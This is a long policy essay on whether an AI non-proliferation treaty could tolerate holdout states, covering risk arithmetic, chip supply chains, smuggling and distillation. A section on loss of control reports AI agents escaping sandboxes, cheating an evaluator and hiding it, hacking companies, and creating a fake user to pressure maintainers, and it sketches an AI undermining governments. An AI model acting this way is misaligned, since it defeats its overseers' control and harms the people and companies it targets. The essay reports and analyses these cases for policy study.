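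They also argue that the bomb changes a state's position all at once, while AI changes it gradually. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms how other governments treat its owner. An old, crude AI model does not, and a better one gives a somewhat larger advantage. If that is right, no single model turns a holdout into a new kind of threat.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". This is a large exception to their argument, because the strictest treaty proposals are about superintelligence. Their essay is a strong objection to controlling AI in general but a much weaker one to banning superintelligence, the one kind of system they admit might resemble the bomb.

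### "Cannot be stopped" and "need not be stopped"

Critics of non-proliferation often conflate the claim that governments cannot stop a determined holdout from getting powerful AI with the claim that they do not need to, because they can live with the result. The first can be true without the second. For example, nobody can stop influenza from crossing borders, and it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

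If holdouts cannot be stopped and would do enormous harm, that is a reason for alarm. Suppose an attempt to stop a holdout would kill a million people on average, counting the risk of a wider war, and had a 10 percent chance of working. It would save lives on balance if the holdout's project would otherwise kill more than ten million people on average. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.125 percent risk of human extinction amounts to ten million expected deaths. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent would favour the attempt even if it had only one chance in 800 of working. Against a nuclear-armed holdout, the attempt might kill 100 million people, and at the same 10 percent risk it would need one chance in eight of working.

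So a person who fears extinction has little reason to relax if holdouts are hard to stop, and may conclude that governments need harsher methods. That person might change their mind if shown that trying to stop holdouts would do too much damage, that the holdouts would do little harm, or that some other defence would work better.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release engineered pathogens, and that one attack might kill millions. She also thinks that trying indefinitely to keep such models from spreading would be oppressive and futile. Many supporters of open-weight models make only this second point, and Toner objects that this "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem".

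Her explanation of why control fails also shows where it might succeed. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, even as matching older capabilities gets cheaper. She compares the second trend to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in a large plot of land were enough, and inspectors ended up watching every landowner. In AI, she says, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments therefore have a fair chance of limiting who builds the most advanced systems, but almost no chance of permanently denying everyone a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox.

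Superintelligence would start in the easier category, because only a few states could attempt it at first. If research continued, many more could attempt it later, and it would move into the harder category.

Koonin argues forcefully that holdouts cannot be stopped. He ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear programmes are the easiest, since they need large plants and leave physical traces. Biological weapons come next, because companies that make DNA can screen orders and trials need test subjects. He puts AI last, and says a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". That is a fair description of someone training a modest model, but a state attempting superintelligence would probably need enormous data centres.

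Koonin says much less about whether holdouts need to be stopped. He considers the concern about AI legitimate, and recommends shaping its development and strengthening resilience because he thinks those are achievable. In a companion Hoover paper, the historian Niall Ferguson argues that the race between the United States and China is dangerous enough to warrant a rapid détente built on AI arms control. Koonin notes that the two papers agree on how grave the problem is. Someone convinced by both would think that the world needs a treaty but is unlikely to get one that works.

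### How a capable holdout could be tolerable

The best source for the claim that holdouts need not be stopped is the work of Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products and people have to change how they work, which Kapoor and Narayanan expected to take decades. They also called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

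By late 2026 they give more weight to fast progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly the effects arrive. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

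A holdout would face the same delays. Even if it trained an excellent model, it would still have to rebuild its industries and armed forces around it, which would give other governments time to watch and respond. Having that kind of time is much of the reason other states could tolerate the Indian and Pakistani bombs. A holdout's AI could even be easier to tolerate than a bomb, which a state can use as soon as it has one.

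Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight Institute, May 2026) that the argument from slow adoption does not cover attackers, who do not have to reorganise anything before causing harm. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, similarly expects the harm from AI to come from people misusing models that companies have released. To deal with misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

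The main precedent for this view is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars' worth of damage, and for a time teenagers could take down leading websites. Companies responded by improving their software, paying people who reported flaws, and repairing flaws faster, and governments did not restrict computers. Automated tools that find flaws at a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from these tools because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. In biology, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

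These defences work the same way whether an attacker uses a holdout's model, an American company's model or no model. A treaty that depends on denying chips has one main point of failure. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo such a treaty.

Toner suggests timing the defences to what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the gap between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of similar models. During that gap, governments can learn from the leading models what attackers will soon be able to do, and prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. Toner supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the release of open-weight models.

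This strategy fits poorly with a treaty that caps training. Members that stop at the cap lose the early warning that more advanced models would have given them, and a holdout that passed the cap would be the first to learn what such models can do.

Coercing holdouts would also be difficult and intrusive. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though it could rely on controlling a scarce material. For AI, they expect enforcement to spread to open-weight models, ordinary customers' access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters to say how far they would go. MIRI's drafts do specify their restrictions on researchers.

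Horowitz and Kahn would focus on standards like those set by the bodies that govern civil aviation and telecommunications, or by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Holdouts do less damage to such arrangements. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention, but ships still follow most of its rules.

### Defences that governments have not built

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. That is a reason to invest in it, but the claim that the world can live with capable holdouts therefore depends on work that governments have mostly not done. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American power grids and other critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. But the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion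 to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done little to build resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. The American government is bad at this, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They still think resilience is the better investment. But a sceptic could fairly ask why governments too disorganised to protect their own hospitals would do better at building resilience, which involves far more people than a chip ban does.

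Poorer countries would also have less to spend. A rich treaty member might withstand the attacks that a holdout's models made possible, while a state with weak hospitals and old software could not. The richer state would probably decide whether to tolerate the holdout.

### The reply from those who expect a takeoff

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and improves very rapidly. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's members answer that Kapoor and Narayanan judge the speed of adoption by cautious institutions such as hospitals. They think the most aggressive users will set the pace, and they say doctors were already consulting chatbots without waiting for hospital approval.

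AI companies are the first users who matter. They face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay them much. AI Futures Project expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. The resulting systems could then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. A holdout's national laboratory could adopt AI just as aggressively. The country's hospitals might take twenty years to adopt the technology, but that delay would not protect anyone from what the laboratory built.

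*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and tells us little about how dangerous the technology could become. Rejecting the nuclear analogy also doesn't show that AI is safer than the bomb. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists several limits of the analogy, one of which makes AI look worse. Nuclear security is about controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

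It is not obvious how resilience would deal with that. Toner says her argument does not extend to AI takeover, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan do extend their argument to loss of control. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, as the most speculative of the risks they consider. They also argue that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal technology.

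### What would count against each side

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which members of both camps wrote for Asterisk in 2025, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys such a system within the decade. Three of the *AI 2027* writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI.

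Most evidence available before then cannot settle the question, because both camps expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing tests within a few years and to have gradual economic effects until strong AGI arrives. They also agreed that AI would probably not be discovering new science independently by early 2029. That forecast has already failed in mathematics, where an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems in 2026, mostly from a single prompt each.

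Kapoor and colleagues attribute results like this to a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models. If reviewers began accepting the papers, and AI progress sped up sharply as companies handed their research over to AI, the case for living with holdouts would be much weaker. If companies fully automated AI research and progress still did not accelerate much, that would be strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's position. Partial automation with a modest speed-up would not favor either camp, because both predicted it.

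The relevant evidence is different for misuse. Resilience would look inadequate if someone caused mass casualties with an AI capability that defenders had known about for a year and prepared for. The case for non-proliferation would weaken if anyone could download dangerous models for several years and attackers tried to use them without doing exceptional damage.

The two camps also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. So on either view, a holdout that let outsiders see its AI research would be easier to tolerate than one that hid it. Kapoor and colleagues can test only the agents they can get, and a secretive state would be unlikely to offer its own. Other states might then have no clear evidence that tolerating it was a mistake until it had built the kind of system that the strictest treaties are meant to prevent.

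## How much harm one holdout could do

The four views disagree about airstrikes, chip controls and resilience largely because they disagree about what one country's failure would do to everyone else.

Each extra nuclear arsenal adds limited danger. Pakistan's bombs threaten India far more than Brazil, and a country with 50 warheads can do less damage than one with 5,000. Governments could also learn from a disaster. If terrorists stole and used a Pakistani warhead, the other nuclear states would presumably guard theirs more closely afterwards.

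Neither limit would apply to an uncontrolled superintelligence if MIRI is right that building one anywhere threatens every state. Nobody could learn from a mistake afterward, and the most careless builder could determine the outcome for everyone. Suppose nine countries had projects, eight with a 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe and the ninth with a 30 percent chance. The total risk would be about 35 percent. Halving the risk in all eight careful countries would reduce the total only to about 33 percent, while halving it in the careless one would reduce the total to about 22 percent.

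### What a treaty is worth with one holdout

These totals come from the formula for independent risks. To find the chance that at least one project causes a catastrophe, multiply together the chances that each project does not, and subtract the result from 1:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the risk from the first project, p₂ the risk from the second, and so on.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the states willing to join a treaty would carry a combined risk of 30 percent without it and 2 percent with it, while one holdout carries 5 percent either way. The total risk is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or 33.5 percent, without the treaty and 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 percent, with it. The holdout is then the largest remaining danger, because the total would fall to 2 percent if it stopped. But the treaty still removes about four-fifths of the original risk. The holdout's own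 risk would have to rise from 5 percent to about 32 percent to cancel the benefit.

| Illustrative case | Members' risk | Each holdout's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, one holdout | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Treaty, one holdout | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Treaty, holdout's risk doubles | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Treaty, three holdouts | 2% | 5% | 16.0% |
| Treaty, break-even | 2% | 32.1% | 33.5% |

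A holdout matters more when the treaty works well. In this example, persuading the holdout to stop would cut total risk by 3.5 percentage points without a treaty and by 4.9 points with one. MIRI wants members to stop almost completely, so it makes sense that it worries so much about outsiders, but this does not mean that a treaty with a holdout is useless.

Real risks would be correlated, which would make the totals somewhat lower. If controlling superintelligence turned out to be easy, it would probably be easy for everyone, and a method that failed in one country might fail in another. In the extreme case, where the holdout failed only in situations where the members would also have failed, the total would be 30 percent without the treaty and 5 percent with it, so the treaty would still be well worth having.

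The holdout's 5 percent also combines two probabilities, that it would build superintelligence and that it would then lose control. A 50 percent chance of building it and a 10 percent chance of then losing control give 5 percent, as do a 5 percent chance of building it and near-certain loss of control. Suppose other governments would accept a 1 percent risk from a holdout. If they thought loss of control was almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, they could accept only a 1 percent chance that it would build superintelligence. If they put loss of control at 10 percent, they could accept a 10 percent chance that it would build superintelligence, and teaching the holdout better safety methods would help about as much as denying it chips.

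Experts are very divided on the second question. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

### When the treaty would stop helping

If a holdout's risk stayed the same whatever members did, any treaty that lowered the members' risk would lower the total. Such a treaty could raise the total only by making the holdout more dangerous.

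Theft could increase the risk from a holdout. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks that if American companies slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He estimated that fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. A treaty that stopped members' training but left their best methods easy to steal could move much of the members' risk to a less careful holdout. If the holdout's risk rose to 20 percent, the total in the example would be 21.6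 percent, and most of the treaty's benefit would be gone.

The treaty might also make a holdout more reckless. If the holdout expected other states to bomb its data centres, it might hurry and skip safety tests. Treaty members would also be less able to help if something went wrong, because the cap would leave them with weaker AI for investigating or containing a runaway system.

The risk from a holdout also accumulates over time, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last for decades. A holdout that posed a 1 percent risk each year would pose a cumulative risk of about 5 percent over five years and about 26 percent over thirty. The treaty would still not be a mistake, because people would have had those thirty years, and members could have used them to work out how to control superintelligence and share the answer. If they made no progress, though, the treaty would mostly have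 postponed the danger.

The treaty would do little if the holdout had been the source of most of the risk. The treaty would keep most of its benefit if a small country refused to sign, but could lose most of it if the country with the leading AI companies refused.

### Evidence that developers could lose control

For one builder to endanger everyone, AI systems would have to escape their makers' control, and the escape would have to be impossible to contain. The evidence for the first condition is considerably stronger than it was a year ago.

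Between May and July 2026, AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, describes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* how the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps.

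Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, got out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports another case that Christiano described, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When people got in its way, it created a fake user to persuade them that its request was reasonable, and hacked the email of the person who maintained the code.

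OpenAI responded in August by pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It explains its newer safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

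These incidents show that agents can pursue goals their makers did not intend, even at companies that have thought about the problem for years. They also show that those companies could notice and stop this behaviour. Whether a holdout would do the same is uncertain. OpenAI was able to stop for eleven days and explain why in public. A government that had refused a treaty because it wanted to win a race, or that feared an attack on its data centres, would have more reason to carry on and say nothing.

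The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that all three conditions researchers had warned about were present that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will be able to control more capable agents.

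Christiano goes much further. He began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) recounts in *Driverless*. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even an American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. In an interview the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. Assuming that a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks developers who rushed would lose control in well over 30 percent of the cases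 where they built it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports a 50 percent chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

Christiano's warning carries some weight because he used to be one of the more optimistic people in the field. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would improve fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He also has access to information about OpenAI that outsiders lack, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has called a 10 percent risk of human extinction "not unreasonable".

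But nearly all of this evidence is about leading American developers. Governments can learn a lot from it about the 30 percent in the worked example, the members' risk without a treaty, and much less about the 5 percent. A country with a few thousand chips and a model two years behind may be careless, but it probably cannot yet build an AI capable of a takeover as Christiano defines it.

### Evidence that the harm could be slower or containable

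In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and a model's ability to copy itself without help. They rated how well each study measured what it claimed to measure, how much of the property it covered, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. Overall they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". Seven assessments supported strategic deception to some degree, but the two on autonomous replication conflicted. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own situation, partly because it is hard to tell whether a model understands its situation or has memorised facts about itself.

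This judgement about the quality of the evidence does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. The studies mostly used artificial settings, and they covered systems available up to mid-2025, before the OpenAI incidents. Uuk and colleagues also note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. But their sample was probably tilted towards alarming results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. A government that wanted firm proof before acting against a holdout would not find it in these studies, and might not be able to get it until too late.

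Others blame the same incidents on bad management. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the UN panel for treating the Hugging Face breach mainly as a problem with the model. They think OpenAI failed to supervise its systems and should face ordinary corporate liability. The panel partly agrees, since its first lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. If Tucker and colleagues are right, good regulation would make AI projects much safer, and a well-governed holdout might be tolerable. A badly governed one would still be a problem, because other countries' courts and regulators could do little about a state laboratory there.

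There is also a case for expecting slower progress, although forecasts are closer together than they were. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, a holdout would probably have many more years to change its mind, and other governments would have more time to watch it and build the defences that supporters of resilience want. But a 20 percent chance within about two years is not reassuring, and both men agree that the world needs a plan.

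The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between costly and impossible recovery as critical, and adds that an irreversible loss would not always mean extinction, since it could leave people alive but permanently marginalised.

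If people could recover from a holdout's failure, even after heavy losses, it would be more like a nuclear accident or a pandemic, which does terrible damage but leaves other governments able to respond. The one-builder argument holds only if the failure is irreversible. The 2026 incidents were neither kind of disaster, because companies stopped the agents fairly quickly, so they cannot show which kind a more capable system would cause.

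In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano gives one reason to doubt that governments could contain a capable system. He describes an AI that recruits human allies, plays people with conflicting goals against each other, and makes it unclear whether the AI, a company or a government is to blame. Containment would be even harder across a border. If a holdout's AI attacked foreign networks, other governments might not know whether the holdout had ordered the attack, and might retaliate against the government best placed to shut the system down.

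### Loss of control, misuse and military dominance

So far "harm" has mostly meant loss of control. Scher and colleagues separate it from the other large risks of advanced AI, such as engineered pathogens, wars and extreme concentrations of power, which they think humanity would probably survive. A holdout could contribute to any of these, but what makes it dangerous differs in each case.

For loss of control, the holdout's intentions hardly matter. A friendly democracy that built superintelligence with poor safety methods would be more dangerous than a hostile dictatorship that built it with good ones. Washington tolerated Israel's bomb partly because Israel was a friend, but that would be a bad reason to tolerate an Israeli superintelligence project. A state that cannot build superintelligence poses almost none of this danger, so a treaty against loss of control could tolerate most holdouts,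 but it could not make exceptions for allies. A holdout that built superintelligence would also be among the first victims, which gives it a reason to be careful that it does not have with an ordinary weapon. That reason applies only if the holdout believes in the danger, and it may well have refused to sign because it does not.

People could also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. A holdout with no superintelligence project of its own could therefore still matter if it sheltered someone who wanted to release a superintelligence.

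Misuse depends much less on being at the frontier. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might cross the company's threshold for critical cyber capabilities. A holdout that reached the same level a year or two later could cause trouble without training runs anywhere near the largest. It could publish the weights, sell access without checking customers, or let criminals operate from its territory. Each attack would do limited damage, so the danger would add up roughly as it does with nuclear arsenals, on top of the misuse of member states' models that would happen anyway. A treaty against misuse could tolerate several holdouts if members' defences improved quickly enough, and it would gain more from a holdout's agreement to control its exports than from its agreement to a training cap.

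Unlike the other harms, military dominance requires the holdout to keep control of its AI and get ahead of everyone else, so the danger depends heavily on its intentions and the size of its lead. A minor power that matched last year's models would gain little, since its rivals would already have better ones. Under a strict treaty, a holdout could gain a dangerous lead by continuing development while members stopped, which is why Finke would let members leave on four months' notice.

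A government's main fear therefore affects which holdouts it can accept. One that fears domination by China might welcome an American project outside the treaty, while one that fears loss of control would have to object to both American and Chinese projects. Governments in the same coalition could agree that a holdout was dangerous and still disagree about whether to help make its AI safer, because better control would reduce the risk of a global accident but make the holdout more formidable.

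## Whether a holdout can be denied chips, models and expertise

The danger from a holdout depends partly on whether it could build a superintelligence, and other states can make that less likely by withholding what it needs. The nuclear regime tries to do this with the explosive material in bombs, which is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in usable amounts in nature, so a state has to make them in large plants or get them from someone else. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. A good designer can manage with less, but the amount needed does not shrink every year.

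India and Israel made plutonium in reactors, and Pakistan enriched uranium in centrifuges. Leading AI chips are much harder to make than either material. Pakistan learned to enrich uranium in about a decade, while China, with far more money and engineers, still cannot make chips as good as Taiwan's. But companies sell millions of AI chips a year for ordinary business, and nobody has ever sold bomb material that way. The number of chips a developer needs to reach the same capability also falls each year.

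### How companies make an AI chip

American companies, mainly Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, design most AI chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips.

The designer sends the design to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits on wafers of silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can probably run the process used to make most of these chips. A new fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers need rare expertise to get enough working chips out of each wafer.

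Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab without these machines can use older ones and print each layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, works this way and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

The processor also needs memory that can feed it data quickly. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor, an arrangement called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two or three companies dominate the market. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American.

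Denial would therefore need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to refuse sales to holdouts. Japan matters too, because Taiwan's fabs use its equipment. If the Netherlands defected, a holdout could buy ASML's machines but would need years to build a fab around them, whereas if Taiwan defected, it could get finished chips almost at once. China would also have to cooperate, since it makes its own AI chips and could sell them. Countries that chips pass through, such as Malaysia, would have to monitor their warehouses and data centres. That is perhaps a dozen governments, far fewer than the 45 that had to agree on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India.

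### Who has the chips

About 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. China's share includes chips it makes itself. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures electrical capacity instead, and finds that the United States had 67 percent of the capacity of the AI data centres it identified in 2024. It projects a US share of 73 percent for 2030, with ten countries hosting 93 percent of the total.

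Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce chips with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's output this year, and expected that share to fall to 2 percent in 2027 even on very generous assumptions about Chinese production.

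Memory is the main constraint on China's AI chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

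Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is useful for judging a race, but not for judging whether a country could exceed a treaty cap, which is a fixed number. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. If all its chips worked on one training run at half their top speed, they would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. In practice Huawei's software is still a handicap. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's. But a country that can build sites like Horinger has far too much computing power for denial to keep it under the cap.

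### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total, implying a total of roughly two million. The estimate combines evidence of chips that disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers with evidence of sales inside China. Its 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

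Individual smuggling cases have been large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), TSMC was also deceived into making about 3 million processors for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, with about as much computing power as a million H100s. Those processors may have given China more computing power than all the smuggled chips.

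Renting chips is easier than smuggling them. Current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres abroad, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds no cap on how much they can rent, even of the more advanced chips. The cloud companies do not publish how much these customers rent. If a provider cut off a customer's access, the customer would still have the weights of any model it had already trained.

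These leaks happened under export controls that were weaker than a treaty would be. Reselling banned chips is legal inside China, for example, but presumably wouldn't be if China joined. US policy has also wavered. In 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, to Chinese companies. Beijing then held up the deal, partly because it did not want to depend on American chips, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

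A small holdout would need far fewer chips than China would. One Chinese dealer described a single order for 2,000 chips. If those were H100s, they could reach MIRI's cap in about six days.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than China's chip supply would suggest. According to Epoch AI, they trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Finke uses the same average. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind.

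Stanford HAI, by contrast, says the gap has almost completely closed, but also warns that the benchmarks behind such comparisons are increasingly unreliable. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its scores in one kind of coding test. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found the same model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. The government tests are the better guide to dangerous capabilities, but either way the gap is probably less than a year.

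After several years of chip controls, China's models are only months behind America's, even though China has around a seventh of America's computing power. The gap in computing power could matter more if companies hand AI research over to AI, because the number of chips would then limit how many AI systems a country could put to work on research.

### Getting by with fewer chips

A shortage of chips delays a holdout so little partly because training methods improve. The threefold yearly reduction in computation that Scher and colleagues cite is an average, and a single idea can achieve more. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Better data also helps. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several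 benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, after its developers carefully selected and cleaned the training data. MIRI's research ban is meant to stop such improvements. An entirely different approach to AI that needed few chips could defeat the cap without warning.

A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, but training it takes much less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch. A holdout could do this through ordinary customer accounts. Scher and colleagues mention barring non-parties from members' models as a possible further step, though companies would then have to work out who was behind each account. Even then, the holdout could question open-weight models on its own chips. Under MIRI's definition, a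 training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the computation used to produce the answers would not seem to count towards the cap.

Stealing the weights saves even more. A trillion-parameter model, about the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. That fits on a cheap portable drive, and an ordinary 100-megabit connection could send it in less than a day. Running it takes about 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, few enough to escape registration under MIRI's agreement. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, a treaty has to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

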